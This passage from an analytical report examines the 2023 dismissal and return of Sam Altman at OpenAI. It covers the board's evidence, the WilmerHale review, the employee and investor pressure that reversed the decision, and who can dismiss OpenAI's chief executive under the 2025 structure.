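Because of this secrecy, nobody tested the memo properly. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through it with Sutskever section by section. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he had not asked Lightcap. He had also repeated Murati's claim that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, without asking Brockman. Sutskever explained that he had fully believed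 Murati and that checking "didn't occur to me."

He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so and recalled no discussion with the other directors about it. He told Eddy that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He said secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

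Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. On November 16 the board voted, and he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Murati had supplied much of the board's evidence about Altman. Nobody has shown that she did so to get his job, and by Toner's account she did not want it unless the board could first "legitimize" its decision. But her appointment gave everyone involved a reason not to explain where the evidence came from.

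### The specific complaints

No single incident led to the dismissal. Toner testified, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior'" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The known complaints vary considerably in seriousness and in the strength of the evidence for them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to trial reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she came to believe that Altman did not want to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis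 is close to Musk and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's. Both accounts describe a failure to inform the board, not a lie about the launch.

The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, so its profits would not go to OpenAI's investors. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Even if that is right, the directors needed to know that he owned it.

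Zilis raised a related worry about Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She thought a possible deal between Helion and OpenAI had come "out of left field", since Helion had no product yet. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after Altman's return, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent a note listing them. Taylor was not on the board before the dismissal, so he had no firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the earlier directors.

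The complaints about safety approvals come closest to an accusation that Altman lied about something important. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, the deployment safety board, reviewed new models before release. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

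Another complaint about the committee involved a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the committee. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. Her evidence is stronger than most of the memo because she described a statement made to her and a check she made herself. Sutskever included the episode in his memo but had not spoken to Kwon. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

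The last dispute concerned a paper Toner published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out.

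If Toner is right that Altman tried to push her off the board, this was the most direct threat to the board's independence, because a chief executive who can get a critical director removed is choosing his own overseers. It also gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone. A board with more independent members could have asked her to stay out of the vote, but without her the other three directors who voted to dismiss him would have been one short of a quorum. Sutskever was unlikely to be acting out of loyalty to Toner when he sent her evidence against Altman soon afterwards, since he had recently been willing to see her leave.

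### Altman's answer and the lawsuit

Altman denies that he was dishonest. When Altman testified on May 12, 2026, Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all said under oath that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he did not know exactly what they had said but disagreed. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth. "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," Altman answered, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say that. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," DW reported.

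Other witnesses supported Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard, which carried Reuters' report on the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attack on Altman's honesty "character assassination". Achiam's testimony doesn't contradict the directors' evidence, since a chief executive could be open with colleagues and still keep things from the board. Murati's testimony is harder for Altman's side to answer. Asked whether she had thought Altman honest in the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." But she also said her criticisms were entirely about management, which fits Altman's account better than Sutskever's.

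Many of the witnesses had something at stake. Musk owns a competing AI developer. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman came back. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. But his financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He therefore had little to gain from damaging Altman and reason to soften his account, yet he stood by the memo at trial.

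The court dismissed Musk's claims without settling the dispute. Musk had claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI betrayed the charity's purpose and enriched themselves, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

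No court has ruled on whether Altman was candid with his board. A trial decision on the main claims in Musk's lawsuit might not have settled the question, because his argument about the charity did not depend on whether Altman had misled the directors in 2022 and 2023. The lawsuit did make much of the evidence public, after the directors had released almost none.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI had already commissioned its own inquiry. After Altman returned, the new board formed a special committee of two new directors, Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023 to conduct the inquiry. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and reported to the committee in March 2024.

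OpenAI's published summary of WilmerHale's findings gave some support to both sides. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to his dismissal, and that the November 17 announcement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. The directors had believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

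WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors dismissed Altman. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the board's announcement. Murati, too, testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

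WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." OpenAI's new board took this as support for keeping him, and said it had full confidence in him and Brockman. But the finding meant only that the board was not obliged to dismiss Altman, and conduct that does oblige a board to dismiss its chief executive is rare. In a wide range of other cases, directors can reasonably decide either way, and WilmerHale put Altman's case somewhere in that range.

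The summary also leaves out whether Altman's disputed statements were true. WilmerHale confirmed that the announcement reflected what the directors thought, but they could have been sincere in believing that Altman misled them and still been wrong. OpenAI did not publish the report itself, so outsiders cannot see what the lawyers concluded about the GPT-4 approvals, the startup fund or the attempt to remove Toner.

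Zilis testified that this bothered her more than anything else about the aftermath, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened. As the review began, Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at another firm, said it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. Companies often keep such reports private to protect witnesses and avoid giving material to people who might sue them. But OpenAI was asking the public to accept that the matter was closed, and a summary released by a board that had already reinstated Altman was weak evidence for that. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he doubted the integrity of the review, and Sutskever said he had been too far removed from it to judge.

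People still disagree about whether the directors were acting on fears about AI safety. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. But Fried and Reiter think the directors apparently acted at least partly because they believed that OpenAI's safety-focused mission demanded it. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the goal was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", according to Fortune (2023). McCauley testified that the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

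These accounts are easier to reconcile if the directors were worried about whether Altman was telling them the truth about safety reviews, rather than whether a particular model was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, made this distinction at trial. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told people that none was needed, the board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts, and the court never decided whether they had.

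### Judging the person who supplies the facts

"We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. A board that doubts its chief executive's honesty can't resolve its doubts by asking the chief executive for better information, as it could if it only doubted a forecast. It has to ask other people, and nearly everyone who knows the answer works for the chief executive.

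How strongly a false statement suggests that a chief executive is dishonest depends on how the directors found it. Suppose an honest chief executive accidentally gets 2% of statements to the board wrong, while a dishonest one misleads the board in 20% of them. The directors start out believing that there is a 5% chance theirs is dishonest. They check five statements at random and find that two are false. That result is about 54 times as likely with a dishonest chief executive as with an honest one, so the probability of dishonesty rises to about 74%.

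Now suppose that a senior manager who wants the chief executive gone has seen all 100 statements and brings the directors two false ones. An honest chief executive would make at least two mistakes in 100 statements about 60% of the time, so a determined critic could usually find two. The directors see the same number of false statements as before, but the probability that the chief executive is dishonest rises only to about 8%.

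OpenAI's directors found some of the evidence against Altman themselves. They had not been looking for complaints about him when they found out about ChatGPT, and Toner compared what he had told the board about GPT-4 with what the safety committee had approved. But most of the memo consisted of examples chosen by Sutskever, who had wanted Altman out for a year and relied mainly on one colleague. That doesn't make his many examples false, though the directors could have learned much more by interviewing the people he named, especially those with no quarrel with Altman.

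Sutskever feared that if Altman found out about the discussions, he would make them disappear. This fear was reasonable, because Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, Altman had already discussed removing Toner, and the attempt to dismiss him would fail if any one of the other four directors changed sides. But by keeping the discussions secret from Altman, the directors gave up the chance to hear his explanations and check their evidence. When employees and investors asked for reasons, the directors had a memo full of secondhand claims, and Altman's successor did not want to be named as its source.

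One defence of the directors is that they could not oversee the company if they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. On this view, that was reason enough to replace him without establishing who was lying, even if the distrust began with misunderstandings. Schizer supported part of this argument when he testified that a chief executive's failure to give a nonprofit's board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. The law also allows directors to dismiss an officer without cause. The objection is that directors could then justify any dismissal by citing their own distrust, however weak the evidence. Altman's supporters could fairly complain that he lost his job over accusations he had never seen.

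The directors could have hired a firm such as WilmerHale before they voted. The firm's later review took three months, and it would have been hard to keep a review that long secret from Altman, but a few interviews with Kwon, Lightcap and the members of the safety committee might have taken only days. The directors could also have put Altman on leave while the lawyers worked. He would have learned of the accusations, but he would have had less power over the witnesses, and the board could have promised employees an answer by a certain date. It is impossible to know whether the staff would have accepted a suspension more calmly than a dismissal.

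When the review ended, OpenAI's new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline that lets employees and contractors reach the directors without going through management. The hotline would have made little difference in 2023, because the directors did receive complaints then but had no safe way to find out whether they were true.

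## How employees, investors and Microsoft reversed the dismissal in five days

The four directors who dismissed Altman told almost nobody in advance. On the evening of Thursday, November 16, they told Mira Murati she would become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, according to court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire. OpenAI's other investors got no notice, and its managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter summary of the episode.

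### From the announcement to the agreement

The directors dismissed Altman at noon San Francisco time and published their statement immediately. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers also resigned. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

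On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). Lightcap had ruled out the reasons most likely to persuade employees that the directors were right.

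Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company to investors, while other investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. Dozens of people, including employees, gathered at his house. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to reinstate him and resign, then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline for avoiding a mass resignation.

Microsoft prepared for the talks to fail. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning.

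On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati and other executives urged the directors to reinstate both men and resign. Instead, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab.

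Sutskever testified that the directors also met Anthropic about a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he was "not excited" by the idea, and the merger did not happen.

On Monday, November 20, employees wrote in an open letter to the board that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and warned that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Microsoft had promised every employee a job. The employees also alleged that when OpenAI's executives advised the directors to resign, the directors replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, the Associated Press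 (2023) reported.

Nearly 500 people had signed the letter when the press first published it. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who had compiled it.

Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that unless he changed sides, "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). But he could not reverse the decision alone. Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, and the other three members of the board, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, could still outvote him. No shareholder could remove them, so Altman's supporters had to persuade them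 to give way.

By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over the next board. Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a court exhibit that names the candidates. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. His suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Nadella also testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

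Late on November 21, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Brockman returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman got his board seat back. Altman also accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

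A week later OpenAI gave Microsoft an observer seat, which let its representative attend board meetings without voting. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when WilmerHale's review ended.

### What employees could threaten

OpenAI could not easily have replaced hundreds of experienced staff if they had left together. The employees also had a financial reason to want the dismissal reversed. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to The Information. If current employees had been the only sellers, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

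Investors had paid $300 million at a valuation of $29 billion in an earlier sale in April 2023, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). The price had almost tripled in seven months. The day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected a lower price or no sale at all. The sale went ahead after Altman's return and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note.

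Resigning would normally have cost OpenAI's employees the shares they had been promised but had not yet earned. Microsoft's offer to hire them reduced that cost. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would take roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee, to absorb the team and match their pay and unearned shares. Employees may not have known the figure in November 2023, but they knew they could move to Microsoft together.

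Nobody knows how many employees would have left for Microsoft. Signing the letter carried little risk, and the signatories wrote only that they might leave. Moving would have meant giving up a nearly complete share sale for jobs at a subsidiary that had not existed a week earlier.

### What investors could threaten

OpenAI's venture investors had a claim on its profits but no control over its board. They considered suing the directors, but it was unclear on what grounds. OpenAI had warned them when they invested that the mission came first. According to Oreskovic, Forbes reported that some investors hoped to enlist Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power.

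Investors could also pull out of the share sale or put money into Altman's next company. Some considered writing down their OpenAI shares to zero, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*. These moves would have had little direct effect on the independent directors, who owned no shares, but they threatened employees' wealth and so gave employees more reason to pressure the directors.

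Microsoft's job offer weakened the other investors' position, because if the staff moved there, the venture firms would own part of a company with almost no employees. They needed Altman back at OpenAI, while Microsoft was prepared for either outcome. Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

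### What Microsoft could threaten

OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to those computers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could probably have continued much of their work.

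Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had a say in major decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure required approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%. If those terms still applied in 2023, it could probably have blocked a merger with Anthropic, the directors' only known plan for keeping OpenAI going if its staff left.

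In the messages GeekWire published, Nadella and his colleagues never threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing. Doing so would have damaged Microsoft too, because it had built products on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He feared that the staff would leave en masse and join a competitor, according to The American Bazaar. Hiring them was a better option for Microsoft because it limited that loss. It also weakened the directors, whether or not Nadella intended that.

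### A bargaining example

Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves OpenAI's mission. OpenAI scores 100 if it keeps all its staff under a new chief executive whom the directors trust. It scores 50 if Altman returns without conditions, and 60 if he returns subject to conditions such as an investigation and new independent directors. If a share *s* of the staff leave because of the dismissal, the score under a new chief executive falls in proportion, to 100 × (1 − *s*).

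| Staff expected to leave | Score if the directors refuse to reinstate him | Deals that score higher |
|---|---:|---|
| 0% | 100 | None |
| 20% | 80 | None |
| 45% | 55 | Return with conditions |
| 75% | 25 | Return with or without conditions |
| 97% | 3 | Return with or without conditions |

The directors should refuse any deal if they expect fewer than 40% of the staff to leave. Between 40% and 50%, they should accept Altman's return only with conditions. Above 50%, they would be better off taking him back even without conditions.

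The directors have to decide before anyone has left, so their choice depends on how seriously they take the threat. If they expect half of the 747 signatories to leave, or about 49% of the staff, refusing to reinstate Altman scores just over 51. That is worse than his return with conditions but slightly better than his return without them.

Although 97% of the staff were threatening to leave, the directors could still obtain conditions for Altman's return, because employees, investors and Microsoft also wanted to avoid a walkout. Employees would have lost the share sale, the venture firms might have lost their whole investment, and Microsoft would have faced a bill of about $25 billion. Only the directors could reinstate Altman, but the more damage they expected from a walkout, the fewer conditions they could insist on.

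Employees also had to guess what their colleagues would do. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if everyone stays, and lose value in proportion to the number who leave. If Microsoft's offer is worth $700,000 to that employee, staying is worth more only if they expect fewer than 30% of the others to leave. A public letter with hundreds of signatures can raise everyone's estimate past that point within a day. Investors' estimates of OpenAI's value fell just as quickly, from $86 billion to "apparently zero dollars" during the crisis, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*.

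In the example, every departure does equal damage, though losing a few leading researchers could hurt OpenAI more than losing a hundred other employees. It also leaves out what the employees would do next. If they built the same systems at Microsoft, OpenAI's nonprofit board would have no say over the work, which makes refusing to reinstate Altman look worse. But a director who thought OpenAI was dangerous under Altman might score his return below 3, and could reasonably refuse it even if 97% of the staff left. The alleged remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission follows the same reasoning.

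### Did the directors lose because they were badly prepared?

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They had no lasting successor and no explanation that employees would accept. In January 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still described the reasons for the dispute as "speculative and vague". Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation, and called the old board's handling "amateur city". Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

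The employees' letter supports this explanation. They objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", in the text reprinted by Money Central, and to the directors' competence. Toner said, according to Fortune, that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, but only after she had stepped down. The directors might have kept more of the staff's support if they had said this on November 17 and given one or two well-supported examples.

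The board's poor preparation was partly deliberate. According to The Decoder, the four directors wanted to take Altman by surprise, so they could not consult Microsoft, line up an outside successor or prepare managers without risking a leak. The secrecy helped them win the vote but left them with few allies when they had to defend the decision.

Better preparation might not have been enough. Nvidia's board had an interim chief executive ready when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, but still reinstated him 11 days later. Although the US government was involved, the case suggests that an orderly handover may not protect a board when investors and employees badly want the old chief executive back.

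### Did OpenAI depend too much on its employees and investors?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more weight on OpenAI's dependence on employees and Microsoft. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments under stock market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by abandoning those commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even shareholders who dislike the plan sell. Directors anticipate this and put profit first to avoid a takeover.

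OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders, but it had given large financial stakes to people it could not operate without, whom the note calls "superstakeholders". Employees on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable company to a risky one. Employees with shares gain much more if the company grows quickly, and skilled AI researchers can easily find another job if it fails. Their incentives are therefore much like those of profit-seeking investors, and they can also stop the company from working.

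This theory explains why the pressure on the board was so effective. It is less convincing about why the employees wanted Altman back, and the note is openly speculative about what happened. Employees had a financial interest in his return, but they may also have been angry at how the board treated him or have sincerely thought he was the best person to pursue the mission, and their signatures do not show which of these motives they had.

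Financial motives alone don't easily explain Sutskever's actions. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters. It was worth less in 2023, but he still put a fortune at risk when he voted to dismiss Altman. When he changed his mind, the same action was needed to save both the company and his shares.

The note suggests paying employees partly in shares, with the number of shares depending on whether the company meets safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would control a large part of everyone's pay. Some harms might appear years after employees had received their shares. Even if the scheme changed what employees wanted the company to do, they could still walk out to defend a popular chief executive.

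### Was Altman too important to dismiss?

Five months before the dismissal, the legal scholars Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, described chief executives whose power comes from investors' belief that nobody else could produce the same results, rather than from votes or friendly directors. Even fully independent, conscientious directors hesitate to challenge such a person. The belief has this effect even if it is wrong, as long as people act on it. Hamdani and Kastiel use the theory to explain why sophisticated investors at Uber and the office-sharing company WeWork failed to restrain the founders.

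Within a day of his dismissal, Altman was discussing a new company with investors. Microsoft also began creating a subsidiary that he could run. In *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*, Sundberg (2024) concluded that the episode showed that Altman was indispensable.

Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although they had spent months collecting complaints about his honesty and management. Sutskever's testimony suggests that he expected the company to collapse because other people would follow Altman. A chief executive can therefore be very hard to dismiss even when many colleagues privately want a replacement, if each expects the others to leave.

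Hamdani and Kastiel also argue that this kind of power fades when investors lose faith in the chief executive, and that investors will not tolerate abuses that cost them more than the chief executive adds. These limits protect shareholders better than anyone else, because investors may overlook misconduct that harms outsiders if it does not reduce the company's value. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed partly to prevent such harm.

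Poor preparation, dependence and Altman's standing probably all contributed. A better explanation from the directors could have reduced the number of signatures, but they had only about 60 hours after the announcement to persuade the staff before Microsoft made its offer. After that, employees could leave together for a company with money, computers and access to the technology. In the example above, refusing to reinstate Altman would have been the better choice only if the directors could persuade more than 60% of the staff to stay. That would have been very difficult under any successor whom the staff did not already trust.

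### What the directors gained

Altman made concessions in the settlement. He returned without a board seat and under investigation, and the directors investigating him could have dismissed him again. His messages to Microsoft suggest that he disliked these terms. Smith warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry", meaning Summers, and called the choice too risky. Altman replied that the arrangement was "bullshit" but he would accept it to save the company. According to The Decoder, Toner considered the dismissal a success even though she lost her seat.

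The opposing view is that Altman soon recovered nearly everything he had lost. He had discussed the new directors with Microsoft before they were appointed, and Nadella testified that he did not think safety was the problem the new board had to solve. After the investigation, the board expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined it less than four months after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo was still on the board.

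Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and OpenAI's apparently most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it. Investors soon regained confidence, since the share sale went ahead. The departures are more serious for a board that cared about safety, but they cannot all be blamed on the dismissal, because some researchers might have left anyway if the directors had done nothing about their complaints.

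The most lasting gain was a change in the board's membership. In November 2023 the independent directors needed Sutskever's help to dismiss Altman. By May 2026 Altman was the only OpenAI employee among the eight directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The other seven can outvote him without help from inside the company, though six of them joined during or after the negotiations over his return.

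## Who can dismiss OpenAI's chief executive today

OpenAI's directors can still dismiss Sam Altman. They now sit on two boards, one at the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one at OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. The OpenAI Group board can replace the chief executive directly. Nine people, including Altman, appear to sit on both boards.

OpenAI adopted this structure on October 28, 2025, replacing the capped-profit arrangement of 2019. It had originally proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the new structure only after OpenAI accepted a list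 of conditions, which are the source of many of the rules that now bind the directors.

### Who would have to act

The power to dismiss Altman lies first with the board of OpenAI Group. If that board has nine members, as OpenAI's announcements imply, and its bylaws don't require a larger majority, five votes would be enough when all members are present. Altman has one of the nine votes, so his opponents would need five of the other eight.

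The Foundation chooses those nine directors because it holds a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it keeps these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them, under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation can replace the directors "at any time", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

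The Foundation's power does not depend on how much of the company it owns. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or change its mission. It also needs that approval to issue other shares that vote on directors, so investors can't dilute the Foundation's control by investing more. The Foundation's board could, however, give up its Class N shares.

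If OpenAI Group's board refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation's board could replace some of the Group's directors with people who would. The Foundation appears to have eleven directors, so six would normally be a majority, but nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board and would already have voted on the question. If those nine had voted five to four to keep Altman and voted the same way at the Foundation, and the other two directors both wanted him gone, the Foundation's board would vote six to five against him and could replace one of his supporters on the Group's board. If the nine had voted six to three to keep him, he would survive at the Foundation by six votes to five. Unless someone changes their mind, the Foundation can therefore overrule OpenAI Group's board on Altman's future only when that board has kept him by a single vote.

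Dismissing Altman as chief executive would not remove him from the Foundation's board. The other directors would have to vote him off separately. They can do so because, as Fried and Reiter explain, OpenAI's founding document makes the nonprofit's directors its only members and gives them the exclusive right to elect and remove one another.

Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can also remove OpenAI Group's directors, but not its chief executive. Removing a director takes two-thirds of these shareholders' votes, and they can remove at most a third of the board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months. They cannot choose the replacements. If votes were proportional to shareholdings, Microsoft alone could have blocked any removal when the restructuring closed, because it held more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation.

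Shareholders' right to remove directors is too weak to force Altman out, but they might use it to bring him back. If OpenAI Group's board dismissed him by five votes to four and investors then removed three of the five, his supporters would outnumber his opponents four to two. They could reinstate him unless the Foundation filled the empty seats first. A six-to-three dismissal would be harder to reverse, since removing three opponents would leave a tie. In 2023 investors had no such right and could only apply pressure from outside. Fried and Reiter nevertheless classify OpenAI's mission guardians as "fully insulated" from investors and argue that the 2025 structure largely replicates the old one.

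### The directors and how they got their seats

*Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced two more in July, and a third, Paul Christiano, in September. If nobody has left since then, these are the directors as of early December 2026:

| Director | Background | Joined | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both) | Runs Sierra, an AI start-up | November 2023, in the settlement | Both |
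| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Before 2023; voted to dismiss Altman | Both |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Rejoined March 2024 | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | March 2024 | Both |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | June 2024 | Both |
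| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Foundation only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Both |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Both |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Both |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | September 2026 | Foundation only |

Taylor and D'Angelo got their present seats through the negotiations of November 2023, in which Altman took part. The Foundation's board chose everyone who joined later. Altman was on that board when it added Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano, who make up six of the eleven directors. OpenAI has not said whether or how he voted on them.

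Anyone trying again to dismiss Altman would have to persuade the current directors. All of them except D'Angelo joined when Altman returned or later, and most of their predecessors lost their seats after opposing him.

The newer directors are not necessarily loyal to Altman. Most chief executives have some say in who joins the board, and several of these directors have substantial careers elsewhere and don't much need the seat. Christiano said publicly, on the day he joined, that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risks of its technology to an acceptable level. But outsiders can't tell how independent the directors are, because they have not openly opposed Altman on anything important since 2023.

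### The case for and against sharing directors

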